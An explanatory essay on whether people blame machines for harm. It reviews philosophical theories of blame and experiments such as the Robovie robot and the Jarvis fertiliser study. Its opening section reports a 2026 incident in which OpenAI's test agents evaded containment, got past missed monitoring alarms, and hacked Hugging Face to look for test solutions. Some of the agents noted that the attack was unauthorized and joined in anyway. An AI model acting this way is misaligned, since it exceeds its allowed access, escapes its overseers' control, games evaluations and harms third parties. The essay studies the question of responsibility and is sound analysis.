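# Why people do not blame machines for harm, and whether that will last

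## What blame is, and what it would mean to blame a machine

When a machine does harm, people usually hold its maker, owner or user responsible. Many think blaming the machine itself makes no sense, because it has no soul and no self-awareness. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have each studied part of that belief, but they do not all mean the same thing by "blame".

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its AI models could break into computer systems. The models ran as agents, meaning each received a goal and a set of tools and worked out the steps itself. OpenAI had lowered the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work and had tried to keep them off the internet, but they got online anyway. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the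 test. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the intruders were its own models. Nobody had told them to attack another company, and the law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that they violated the specification OpenAI had written for their conduct. The break-in exposed data at Hugging Face and left the company with a clean-up, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it did not improve the models' score. The incident raises the question of who, or what, is to blame.

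The question has several answers because "to blame" can mean several things. Causal responsibility is having brought about an outcome, with or without fault. A hurricane that wrecks a harbour is responsible only in this sense. Moral responsibility is being related to an act in a way that can make one deserve praise or blame for it. A man whose cruel letter gets lost in the post is morally responsible for his cruelty, even though the letter hurts nobody, nobody blames him and no law applies. Blame is a judgement that someone is at fault for a wrong, often with resentment or a demand for an answer. Villagers can blame a stranger for a fire he had no part in, even if no court ever holds him liable or punishes him. Legal liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or suffer a penalty. An employer can owe damages for what a worker did on the job, even if the employer took every care and nobody thinks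 worse of him. Punishment is hardship that an authority imposes in response to a wrong. A teacher who keeps the whole class in for one pupil's prank punishes children who had no part in it, whom she does not blame and who broke no law.

In the Hugging Face case, these relations do not all point to the same party. The models' actions caused the intrusion, and so did OpenAI's decision to run them with fewer safeguards. There is a good deal of evidence of human fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of trouble and failed to act on others. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the dates. On 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff advised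 that the test could go on. On 5 July a further alarm led to partial repairs, and on 7 July the company resumed the tests. Within days about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI says the people who handled the July alarm did not yet understand what the earlier signs meant.

OpenAI also describes the attack as something "no human directed", while Nguyen and colleagues object that talk of "rogue" agents hides decisions that people made. They could both be right, because people can be at fault for making an attack possible without having ordered it. Any legal consequences may be civil rather than criminal. A law professor quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* doubted that a prosecution would succeed, and experts saw more scope for a civil claim. This doesn't settle whether the models themselves are to blame, which depends on the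 kind of blame in question.

### Resenting a person and managing a thing

Philosophers who write about blame mostly set aside the sense in which we blame a hurricane for damage, meaning only that it caused the damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) distinguishes that sense from the one they study with a point about forgiveness, which it credits to the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi. Someone who forgives a friend for breaking a promise gives up one sort of blame but still believes that the friend broke it. She gives up a response to the friend as a moral agent, and people find this sort of blame odd when it is directed at a machine.

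Much of the later work on blame starts from a 1962 lecture by P. F. Strawson, published as *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). If someone treads on another person's hand by accident while trying to help, it may hurt just as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but the victim will generally feel a resentment in the second case that he does not feel in the first. Strawson argues that resentment is a response to the attitude behind the act. People demand some goodwill or regard from those they deal with, and they resent its absence. Similarly, a benefit calls for gratitude when someone meant to confer it, but not when it was accidental. Strawson calls these feelings "reactive attitudes".

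He then asks what makes resentment fade, and finds two sorts of plea. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" mean that the person did not fail to show regard for others, who still expect it from him. "He's only a child" gives the injured party a reason to stop expecting that kind of regard, for now or for good, and to see the other as someone to manage, treat or train. Later philosophers call the first sort excuses and the second sort exemptions.

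The exemptions rest on what Strawson calls the objective attitude, which he contrasts with the attitude of a participant in a human relationship. The objective attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Someone who takes a wholly objective view of another person can fight or negotiate with him, but cannot quarrel or reason with him. Strawson adds that people can look at normal adults this way for a while, to escape the strain of involvement or out of curiosity. So the attitude people take does not depend only on what sort of being they are dealing with.

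Strawson was writing about human beings, so applying his distinction to machines extends it. Take a driver whose car stalls on a hill. She swears at it, kicks a tyre, and then opens the bonnet to fix it. The repair is plainly management. The swearing looks more like blame, but it falls short of resentment because she does not believe that the car owed her any regard. She is not waiting for it to apologise, and if it starts again she has nothing to forgive. Bennett (2008), in *Accountability (II)*, an exposition of Strawson's lecture, gives a similar example. He writes that people may blame a faulty compass for an accident, but that blame in a stronger sense is a censure and requires them to believe that its object is personal.

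The philosopher Eugene Chislenko sees a smaller gap between the two kinds of blame. He argues that all blame, personal or merely causal, consists in attending to something as a source of badness. On his view, the driver who jabs a finger at her car is doing the same basic thing as a victim who points out a thief. He may well be right about what the two reactions share, but it doesn't follow that the car has anything to answer for. The question of whether a machine can deserve blame arises only for the stronger kind that Bennett describes.

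An older theory, which Bennett attributes to the philosopher Moritz Schlick, hardly distinguishes blame from management. On this theory, holding people accountable means putting pressure on them that may change what they do next time. That would explain why nobody blames babies, on whom such pressure has no effect. It would also make machines easy to blame, because developers already train models with rewards for some outputs and penalties for others, and a penalty for cheating would look a lot like blame. Bennett replies that blame involves something like hostility, whereas people can apply corrective pressure in good humour. He also notes that the same reasoning would have people replace gratitude with encouragement, which almost nobody wants. If he is right, retraining a model does not amount to blaming it.

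OpenAI seems to have consistently taken the objective attitude toward its models after July. It deactivated the unreleased research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it, and sped up the training meant to keep its models' behaviour within bounds. Resenting the models would also require thinking that they should have known better. There is some support for that thought in the records. In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against the goal. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, which summarises the investigators' reports, adds that some agents noted that the attack was outside their brief and joined in anyway, and that a few refused.

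If a human employee had written such a note, he could not use the excuse that he hadn't realised. It is much less clear what the note shows about a language model, which learned from human writing and may express a scruple without having one. Exemption is therefore the more important plea here, because whether the models had an excuse matters only if it makes sense to expect regard from a model at all.

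Even for human wrongdoers, philosophers dispute what blame contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the theories into four families:

- Cognitive theories, on which blame is a judgement, for example that someone showed ill will.
- Emotional theories, on which it takes a feeling such as resentment or indignation.
- Conative theories, which add a motive to the judgement, such as a wish that the person had not done it or a changed intention towards him.
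- Functional theories, which identify blame by the job it does, such as protest.

If blame were only a judgment that someone did wrong, a criminal's accomplice would blame his partner whenever he knew the crime was wrong, yet he can know this and admire his partner for it. Theories that treat blame as an emotion have difficulty explaining how people seem able to blame the emperor Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling anything about it. Defenders of those theories answer that such people only judge Nero blameworthy, without actually blaming him.

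The dispute matters for evidence about whether people blame machines. Suppose a survey asks how much blame a robot deserves, and a respondent picks five on a scale of seven. The answer alone does not show whether she resents the robot, has calmly judged it to be at fault, or means only what people mean when they say that the cat is to blame for the broken vase.

### Agents, patients and autonomy

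A moral agent is a being that others can hold to moral demands and blame for failing to meet them. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent. Whether the July models did wrong is a question about their agency. Whether OpenAI could have wronged a model by deactivating it is a separate question, about whether the model is a patient.

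Consciousness means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the thing that has them. Self-awareness is the ability to represent oneself as oneself, including one's own states and acts. In everyday talk, people don't distinguish the two from each other or from the soul, which many religious traditions regard as an immaterial part of the person. But consciousness and self-awareness are different, and one can exist without the other. An animal might feel pain without having any idea of itself as the one in pain. A program that logs its own errors represents some of its own states in a limited way, but hardly anyone would conclude that it feels something.

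Psychologists often measure the mental abilities that observers believe a thing has, which may differ from those it actually has. Perceived agency is how far people think a thing can plan, remember, control itself and act on purpose. Perceived experience is how far they think it can feel things such as pain, pleasure or fear. A child who is sure that her toy is sad perceives a lot of experience in it, though the toy feels nothing. Adults can make the opposite mistake by underestimating what an animal feels.

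Engineers mean less by "autonomy" than moral philosophers do. Machine autonomy is the degree to which a machine chooses its own means, or its own goals, without step-by-step human instruction. A robot vacuum cleaner that plans a route round the furniture has a little of it. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Loris Degioanni, the chief technology officer of the security company Sysdig, says that people usually set the goals and supply the means, and the agents decide how to get there. He thinks much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling in what its instructions left open. His company sells security software, but he uses the word in its ordinary engineering sense.

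In moral philosophy, an autonomous being governs itself. It can ask whether a goal is worth pursuing and give the goal up for a reason. The July models had plenty of autonomy in the engineer's sense, since they found a way out that their developer had not planned for and divided the work among themselves. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to pursue whatever might help the group, which is closer to choosing a goal. But the company found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them, and adopting a goal because another agent proposed it falls well short of self-government. People who read in the news that an "autonomous" agent attacked a company may picture a culprit, but engineers do not use the word to imply one.

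### Four claims in one belief

The belief that machines are beyond blame because they lack a soul and self-awareness contains four claims. The descriptive claim is that people do not blame machines. The explanatory claim is that people do not blame machines because they see no inner life in them. The normative claim is that people are right not to blame them. The predictive claim is that this attitude will last as machines become more autonomous and reason better. Experiments and surveys can help test all of these except the normative claim, since evidence about whether people blame machines cannot establish whether they ought to.

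Each of the four claims could be true while another is false. People might refrain from blaming machines because they blame the company behind the machine instead, which would make the descriptive claim true and the explanatory claim false. Or the explanatory claim might be true, and people hold back because they see machines as lacking an inner life. They could still be wrong to hold back, either because the machine has an inner life that they have missed or because deserving blame does not require one.

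The normative claim could likewise be true while the descriptive claim is false, if people blame machines and are mistaken to do so. The philosopher Hanna Pickard has argued that people sometimes blame others whom they know to be blameless, so people might blame machines even if they firmly believed machines were innocent. The predictive claim could also come true even if the explanatory claim is false. Courts and insurers might send every complaint to the manufacturer, and people might keep blaming the manufacturer out of habit, whatever they came to think about the minds of machines.

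Some of the four claims depend on others. If people already blame machines, the descriptive claim is false, and the explanatory and predictive claims fail with it because there is no restraint to explain or to last. The explanatory claim also affects how confident we can be in the predictive one. If people withhold blame because machines seem to them to have no inner life, a machine that spoke fluently about its regrets might begin to attract blame without having become any more deserving of it. Someone who is confident of the explanatory claim therefore has a reason to be less confident of the predictive one.

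## How far people do refrain from blaming machines

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow wrote that people "typically baulk" at the idea that AI-driven systems could be morally responsible, and other philosophers have agreed. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, treat this as an empirical hunch and point out that a good deal of evidence goes against it. When psychologists describe a machine that does harm and ask how much blame it deserves, most people give it some. The amount varies a lot between experiments, partly because researchers ask the question in different ways.

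### Robovie and the twenty dollars

In one of the earliest tests, a robot wronged the participants themselves. The psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues at the University of Washington introduced 40 undergraduates, one at a time, to Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. For about 15 minutes, Robovie showed the student round, talked about bonsai trees and complimented the student's shoes. It then kept score in a scavenger hunt, in which the student could win $20 by finding seven items in two minutes. The researchers made the hunt easy enough for every student to find more than seven, but Robovie always said the student had found only five. Ackerman, in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, quotes it telling a student that it never made mistakes like that. Somebody in another room was controlling the robot, but the students thought it was acting on its own.

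Some students accused the robot Robovie of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). Others wanted a human to sort it out, and one told it, "I'm going to talk to the lady."

Each student then had a 50-minute interview. *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) lists the questions. Interviewers asked whether Robovie was a living being, a technology or something in between, whether it could think, whether it had feelings, consciousness and free will, and whether it could be a friend or an enemy. They also asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how responsible Robovie was, and then how accountable, and had an example ready to explain the difference. Students used the same scales to rate a human who had done what Robovie did and a vending machine that failed to give change.

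The resulting paper, *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012), reports that 26 of the 40 students (65 percent) held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On average, they held it less accountable than the human and more accountable than the vending machine.

This is fairly good evidence that people will blame a robot to its face, but weaker evidence of how much they blame it. The 65 percent includes anyone who held Robovie even slightly accountable. The students had also just lost $20 to the robot, whereas they only imagined the human and the vending machine, so fresh annoyance may have raised Robovie's rating. Students rated three parties, but the people who built and programmed Robovie were not among them, so a student who blamed the programmer could say so in the interview but not in the ratings.

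The interviews also give some idea of what kind of blame this was. Ackerman reports that about three-quarters of the students thought Robovie could be forgiven, which would normally suggest that they saw it as a moral agent. But one student said that forgiving Robovie would be easy, the way one forgives a dog that gets mud on the furniture because it is only a dog. In Strawson's terms this is an exemption, which is close to the opposite of holding the robot to account.

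According to Ackerman, half of the students thought Robovie was conscious, but only about 30 percent believed it had emotions. Since 65 percent held it accountable, at least a third of the students must have done so without believing it had emotions.

### An employee, a company and a robot

Stuart and Kneer used a written story instead of a live encounter so that they could change one detail at a time. In the story, a farming company, Shill & Co., puts Jarvis in charge of its potato fields, and Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence that "can make its own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or does not. Then either the season is dry and many people fall seriously ill, or it is rainy and nobody is harmed. Each of 513 people in the United States read one of the twelve versions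 and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

The participants judged the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company. They blamed the company about as much as the employee. They blamed the robot somewhat less than either, except in the version where it did not know about the pollution and nobody came to harm. Knowledge affected blame much more than the type of agent did. It accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 4 percent for the type of agent. When the robot knew about the pollution, its average blame rating was above the middle of the scale.

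Stuart and Kneer conclude that people who blame a robot for what it "knew" mean literally that it knew. To test this, they showed the story again and asked participants how far they agreed with four statements: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it in quotation marks, that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. If participants credited the robot with knowledge only as a figure of speech, they should have preferred the guarded versions for the robot and the plain one for the human. They showed no such preference.

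That conclusion is slightly too strong. Half of the participants had read a story that explicitly described Jarvis as knowing, so their agreement that he knew may show only that they had read it carefully. Participants also rated each statement separately, so they never had to choose between them. The result is still evidence against the idea that people would withdraw the word "knew" as soon as someone offered them a more cautious one.

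The gap in blame can be larger when readers have to imagine what the machine knows and how it decides. Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, took one-line descriptions of people behaving badly and rewrote them for machines. In one, a dog-training robot jabs a dog to make it do tricks, and in another, a weight-loss kiosk remarks on how fat a woman looks in her jeans. The scenarios covered six kinds of wrong: harm, unfairness, betrayal, defiance of authority, degradation and oppression. For all six, people blamed the machines less than the humans and more often said that the machine had done nothing wrong. Maninger and Shank did not tell participants what the machines knew or whether they made their own decisions, whereas Stuart and Kneer told their readers both. This probably accounts for some of the difference between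 the two results, because people seem more willing to blame a machine when they have been told that it knew its action could do harm.

### Less blame when people get hurt

People usually blame a reckless person more when someone is injured than when no one is. In Stuart and Kneer's experiment, participants did this for the employee and the company when Jarvis did not know about the pollution, but they blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain removed the danger. This is the experiment's oddest result, and Stuart and Kneer call it the inverse outcome effect.

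Stuart and Kneer suggest that when people get hurt, others play down a robot's guilt because they are looking for a human culprit. They want somebody to answer for the harm, and a robot cannot compensate the victims or make amends. When nobody gets hurt, they have no such reason to avoid blaming the robot. Participants also attributed less knowledge to the robot that caused illness than to the human in the same position, although the story said that both knew. Stuart and Kneer think this may be how people come to blame the robot less.

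Their experiment did not test this explanation, though it is an attractive one. In every version of the story, Shill & Co. is the business that put Jarvis in charge of the fields, but nobody asked participants how much blame the company deserved. If the explanation is right, people should blame the company more as they blame the robot less. A simpler possibility is that people talk loosely when nothing is at stake and more carefully once somebody has been hurt. That would lower the robot's rating even if nobody was looking for a human to blame.

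The evidence for this effect is also rather weak. Only 181 participants read about a robot, so each version had about 45 readers. The difference between the harmful and harmless versions was barely statistically significant when the robot knew of the risk (p = .047) and not significant when it did not (p = .078). There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a bad outcome does not raise blame for a robot as it does for a human. Even this may not hold everywhere, since Stuart and Kneer cite a study by Hong in which people blamed an automated driver more than a human one for the same accident, and the gap grew as the harm got worse.

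### Blame for acting and blame for standing by

All these comparisons concern a machine and a human who do the same thing. The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues found that people may also expect different things of the two. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, a 2016 paper by Malle and Scheutz, describes experiments in which participants read about a runaway train in a coal mine with four miners on board. The train will hit a wall and kill all four unless somebody switches it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner who is working there. The decision falls to a repairman, a repair robot or an artificial intelligence that watches through cameras. Participants learned what the decision was and used a slider to rate how much blame the decision-maker deserved, from none to the most possible.

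Malle's group had found earlier that people blame a human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, and a robot more for doing nothing than for diverting it. The 2016 experiments added drawings to the story, showing some participants a mechanical-looking robot and others a humanoid one, but kept the wording the same. In the third experiment, the agent had to drop a heavy cart onto the track instead of diverting the train.

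| Experiment and agent | Blame for acting | Blame for not acting |
|---|---|---|
| First, human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| First, mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third, mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

In the first experiment, whether people blamed the human or the robot more depended on what the agent did. They blamed the human twice as much as the robot for switching the train, but blamed the robot slightly more than the human for standing by. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a mechanical robot makes people think of something rational and unaffected by guilt, so they find it more acceptable for the robot to sacrifice one person for four.

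People blamed the humanoid robot, like the human, more for acting than for standing by. Malle and Scheutz tentatively conclude that merely looking human leads people to treat a robot more as they would treat a person. The evidence for this is limited. In the first experiment, the pattern of blame for the mechanical robot differed significantly from the pattern for the human, and the pattern for the humanoid robot did not, but the two robots did not differ significantly from each other (p = .11). People also blamed the artificial intelligence, which had no body, in the same pattern as the human, and Malle and Scheutz admit that they had no ready explanation for this.

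The main result is not very secure either. The difference between human and robot disappeared in the first experiment when the story emphasized the single miner who would die. In the second experiment, with 941 participants, it did not appear even under the neutral wording, and people blamed every agent more for acting. It returned in the third, but was only marginal for the illustrated robot (p = .08). Malle and Scheutz reported the second experiment's failure and point out that a small effect will sometimes not appear. It seems that people sometimes hold machines to a different standard from humans, and that small changes to the story can remove the difference.

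### Why studies of automated cars disagree

Studies of blame for car accidents appear to contradict each other. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared the driving. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado compared automated cars with human drivers in situations of varying difficulty. They found that people blamed the automated cars more, even when the situation would be harder for a machine.

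The two studies differ in whether there is a human in the car to blame. In the case where both err, the human could have prevented the death and did not, so people can blame him without deciding what a machine deserves. When a car drives itself, nobody is at the wheel, and any blame has to go to the car, or to the manufacturer, which people may have in mind when they blame the "car". This difference would fit Stuart and Kneer's idea that people look for a human to hold responsible, since only the first case has an obvious one.

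People also make different comparisons in the two cases. When they judge a shared car, they weigh two mistakes in a single crash, and may think that the human was there precisely to catch the machine's errors. Comparing a human driver with an automated one involves two separate crashes, and sympathy can then lead people to blame the human less. Hong suggested that people partly forgive a human driver because they can imagine themselves in his seat, whereas they don't imagine being the software. Liu and Du, who also found that people blamed the automated driver more, attributed this to stronger negative feelings about harm that a machine causes.

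None of these explanations has much direct support yet. The cleanest test would keep the crash and the question the same and vary only whether a human shares the driving. Research outside traffic suggests that the presence of a human cannot be the full explanation. In work that Stuart and Kneer review, Shank, DeSanti and Maninger described real incidents, such as a program that posted hate speech on Twitter, and varied whether the AI acted alone, under supervision or only as an adviser. People typically found the AI less at fault than the human. They may expect more of an automated car than of a chatbot because the car is built to drive safely.

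### How the question shapes the answer

Researchers have measured blame in several ways, and the same opinion can look quite different from one measure to the next. Suppose a woman reads about a delivery robot that knocks over a child. She thinks the manufacturer is badly at fault and the robot about half as much. If researchers ask her to rate each on a separate scale from 0 to 100, she might put the manufacturer at 90 and the robot at 45. If they instead ask her to divide 100 points between the two, the robot gets 33. If they then add the robot's operator, whom she blames as much as the robot, the robot's share falls to 25, although her opinion of the robot has not changed. And if they ask only whether the robot deserves any blame, she says yes, the same answer as someone who thinks it was entirely the robot's fault.

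People who give a machine a small share of a fixed total of blame may still think it is at fault, and people who rate its blame highly on a separate scale may still blame its maker. Only a fixed total forces people to take blame from one party to give it to another. Stuart and Kneer mention earlier research in which people who blamed an AI system more blamed its owners, users or designers less. On separate scales, this result reflects how people assign blame rather than the arithmetic of a fixed total.

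Blame ratings also depend on whether participants can rate the machine's maker too. In the train experiments they could rate only the agent that made the decision. Someone who thought the programmers were at fault could either give the robot the blame she meant for them or give it none. Malle and Scheutz asked participants to explain their ratings in their own words, and coders read the explanations. In the first experiment 35.5 percent explicitly rejected the idea of blaming an artificial agent, and in the other two 32.5 and 23 percent did. Rejection also depended on the kind of machine. Among participants in the third experiment who saw pictures, 45 percent refused to blame the artificial intelligence, compared with 26 percent for the two robots.

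Many of those who refused set the slider to zero, which pulls down the average. If 35 percent of a group give a robot no blame and the rest give it 43 on average, the group's mean is 28, though hardly anyone in it gave a rating near that. Something similar happened in the first experiment, where participants who saw a single picture gave the mechanical robot an average of 27.8 and the human 38.7. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out the people who had refused to blame the robot at all. This suggests that the robot's average was lower because a sizeable minority would not blame it, while most people blamed it about as much as they would blame a man.

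Leaving those people out, however, changes the question to how harshly people judge a robot once they accept that it can deserve blame. People who do not accept this matter at least as much for the descriptive claim that people do not blame machines.

People's answers also depend on whether they are asked if a machine's act was wrong or if the machine is to blame. In the first experiment, only 16.9 percent of participants refused to say whether the machine's act was morally wrong, less than half the number who refused to blame it. Malle and Scheutz explain that wrongness is more a judgement about an act, while blame is a judgement about whoever did it. A person can think it wrong for a kiosk to insult a customer without blaming the kiosk. Surveys that ask only about wrongness will therefore overstate how ready people are to blame machines.

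### Imagined machines and familiar ones

These experiments date from 2012 to 2022, and almost all asked about machines the participants had never encountered. Robovie's conversation came from a person in another room. Malle's participants read about an "advanced state-of-the-art" repair robot that did not exist. Malle and Scheutz suspected that most people in 2016 had no clear picture of what an "AI" was and so judged one by general ideas of right and wrong. They also expected reactions to change as real machines became part of ordinary life.

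That has now happened, and many of the people who would take such a survey today use AI systems at home or at work. It is hard to say whether this makes them more or less likely to blame a machine. Someone whose chatbot apologises smoothly for its mistakes might find it more natural to hold the chatbot responsible, or she might see it as a company's product because she pays the company for it every month. Nobody seems to have repeated the Robovie experiment with a robot that really holds its own conversations, or Stuart and Kneer's with an AI agent of the kind that attacked Hugging Face. Repeating the second would be especially useful because its story told readers what Jarvis knew. If an agent writes that an attack is "arguably unauthorized", readers have to decide for themselves whether it knew it was doing wrong. The older percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many people would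 blame a machine in 2026.

Even so, the claim that people do not blame machines is not true of people in general. Most people were willing to give a machine at least some blame, both among students who had lost $20 and among online volunteers who read about trains and fertiliser. Whether they blamed it more or less than they would a human depended on what the machine had done, who else was involved and what the researchers asked. The ratings do not show how much of this blame was resentment, and only the Robovie students had a grievance of their own.

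The claim does hold for a large minority. About a third of the Robovie students, and roughly a quarter to a third of the participants in the train experiments, would not blame the machine at all. Some who refused in Malle's studies said that a robot lacks the moral capacities that blame requires. Others said that the programmers were responsible, which people could believe whether or not they thought the robot had an inner life.

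## Whether beliefs about soul and self-awareness explain the attitude

Someone who refuses to blame a machine may say that there is nobody inside it. One explanation is that people hold back because they believe this. That explanation is hard to test as stated, because "nobody inside" can mean at least four things: that the machine has no soul, no experiences, no idea of itself, or no will of its own and only does what somebody set it up to do.

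### Four meanings of "nobody inside"

People can hold any of these beliefs without the others. Many religious people would say that a patient under a general anaesthetic still has her soul, although she feels nothing, does not think about herself and decides nothing. Consciousness and self-awareness can also occur separately. An animal can feel pain without any idea of itself, and a program can log its own errors without feeling anything.

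A person can also lack a will while having the other traits. A man with a severe compulsion may wash his hands fifty times a day while telling himself to stop. He is conscious and aware of his condition, and he has a soul if anyone does, but his decisions do not control what he does. A materialist denies that she has a soul but still thinks she makes up her own mind about whom to marry.

How people would react as machines improve depends on why they withhold blame. If they do so because machines lack souls, better reasoning should make no difference, since people do not expect engineering to give a machine a soul. If they do so because machines lack a will, they will have less reason to withhold blame as machines become more autonomous. If they care about feeling, their reaction will depend on how much machines seem to feel, however well the machines reason.

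### Souls, choices and a cyborg

Before he ran the train experiments, Bertram Malle worked with Andrew Monroe and Kyle Dillon to test whether believing that a character has a soul predicts blame better than believing that it can choose. In the first of their two experiments, described by Brown University (2014), 197 online volunteers each read about one character who broke rules in seven ways, some more serious than others. The character was an ordinary human, a human whose thoughts could not control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, or an advanced robot. The volunteers rated how much blame the character deserved for each act, then said whether it could choose and form intentions and whether it had a soul.

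Volunteers generally thought that the ordinary human and the human without self-control both had souls, but that only the ordinary human had free will. They were sure that the cyborg had free will and mostly thought it had no soul. They blamed the cyborg and the ordinary human most, and the robot and the human without self-control least. So the cyborg received more blame than the human without self-control, even though volunteers generally thought that the human had a soul and the cyborg did not.

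The second experiment, with 124 new volunteers, used four characters: an ordinary human with a soul and the ability to choose, a robot with neither, a human without self-control who had only a soul, and a cyborg that had only the ability to choose. Although 68 percent of the volunteers believed in souls, this belief made no difference to how much they blamed the characters. In-Mind's *Free will without metaphysics*, a summary by Monroe, reports that how able to choose people thought a character was accounted for 52 percent of the variation in blame. Whether they thought it had a soul, or could cause things without being caused to do so, accounted for none. These two beliefs accounted for 7 percent of the variation in whether people thought the character had free will, compared with 41 percent for choice.

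This is strong evidence that a soul matters little when people judge humans and cyborgs, but it is less direct evidence about robots. The robot in the second experiment had neither a soul nor the capacity to choose, so the lack of either could explain why people blamed it little. The evidence that choice matters comes from the other characters, and it applies to robots only if people judge them by the same standard. People probably do, but the experiment did not include a robot that could choose.

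The second experiment also doesn't show whether people would blame something that makes decisions but feels nothing, because none of the four characters could choose without being conscious. Readers presumably thought that both the cyborg, which had a human brain, and the human who could not control himself were conscious. That human received little blame, so being conscious was not enough to attract it.

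Other research suggests that consciousness may be part of what people mean by choice. *Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint* (Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele, 2019) reports five experiments with 1,596 people, which found that people understood free will as conscious choice without constraint. Telling participants that a character had no soul lowered their ratings of its free will, but only because they thought it less able to make conscious decisions. Only a minority reacted this way.

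A woman who says that her chatbot has no soul may therefore mean that it cannot consciously decide anything. If she came to believe that it could, she might drop the objection or conclude that it had acquired a soul. This is a guess about how she would assign fault, because Vonasch and his colleagues asked about free will rather than blame. According to In-Mind, almost all research on the ordinary idea of free will has used Western participants. People from traditions with a different idea of the soul, or of which things have one, might answer differently.

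### Thinking and feeling

Most research on how people see the minds of machines uses two dimensions, experience and agency, that Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner reported in 2007. In an online survey, participants compared thirteen characters two at a time, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot built to interact with people. For eighteen capacities, such as feeling pain and planning, they said which of the two was more capable. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds ratings which rise and fall together. Characters rated as more capable of feeling hunger also tended to be rated as more capable of feeling fear and pleasure, and these capacities made up experience. Self-control, memory and planning went together in the same way and made up agency.

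The robot scored in the middle on agency and low on experience. Participants also said which of two characters deserved more punishment if both had caused a death, and which it would pain them more to harm. Their choices about punishment mainly followed agency, and their reluctance to harm mainly followed experience. A baby, for example, can feel a great deal but plan very little, so people want to protect it and would not punish it. If machines fit the same pattern, they should attract some blame and little protection, and their lack of feeling should do little to excuse them. But only one of the thirteen characters was a robot, so the pattern mostly describes how people think about humans, animals and God.

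Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested the two dimensions separately on machines. They analysed answers from 625 people in the United Kingdom, who read about somebody called Alice. Alice was either a human or one of four machines, with high or low agency and high or low experience. She then did nine questionable things, such as giving women smaller pay rises or cleaning a bathroom floor with an old national flag. For each one, participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional it was. The researchers fitted this equation to the answers:

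W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI

W is wrongness, H is harm and I is intention, with harm and intention running from 0 to 1. The last term allows harm to add more to wrongness when the act seems intentional. The coefficients for harm, intention and their product were 0.204, 0.372 and 0.226 when Alice was human, and 0.334, 0.216 and 0.158 when she was a machine. For an act of middling harm (H = 0.5), changing it from wholly accidental to wholly intentional adds about 0.49 to its wrongness if Alice is human, but only about 0.30 if she is a machine. People gave intention more weight and harm less when judging the human than when judging the machines.

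Zhang and colleagues found that people judged a machine and a human more similarly when the machine was given more agency, but not when it was given more experience. However, they asked about wrongness, and people are more willing to call a machine's act wrong than to blame the machine for it. Dawtry and Callan's experiments on blame also point to agency rather than experience.

The capacity to feel seems to matter more when people decide whether a machine should make a decision at all. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of this. In one, about 240 people read that either a supercomputer or a human committee would decide which prisoners to parole. On a five-point scale of how acceptable this was, the computer averaged 1.80 and the committee 3.42. Participants rated the computer's agency at 2.73 and its experience, or capacity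 to feel, at 1.20, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the committee.

Bigman and Gray then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the computer's low acceptability went along with its lower ratings for mind. Agency and experience both contributed to the gap, and agency contributed more. In another study, a computer or a doctor ordered risky surgery on an injured child, who died, and experience contributed slightly more than agency. In a later version where the child recovered, only agency had a clear effect.

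Bigman and Gray tested directly whether seeing more feeling in a machine would make people trust it with such decisions, since the analysis cannot show this. Participants heard a medical computer speak either in a flat voice, saying that it had no emotions, or in an expressive voice, saying that it did. The expressive version raised ratings of experience from 1.14 to 1.95 on the five-point scale, but acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray suggest that a feeling machine may also unsettle people, cancelling out any gain. The change in perceived experience may also have been too small, since a score of 1.95 still means that people thought the computer felt very little.

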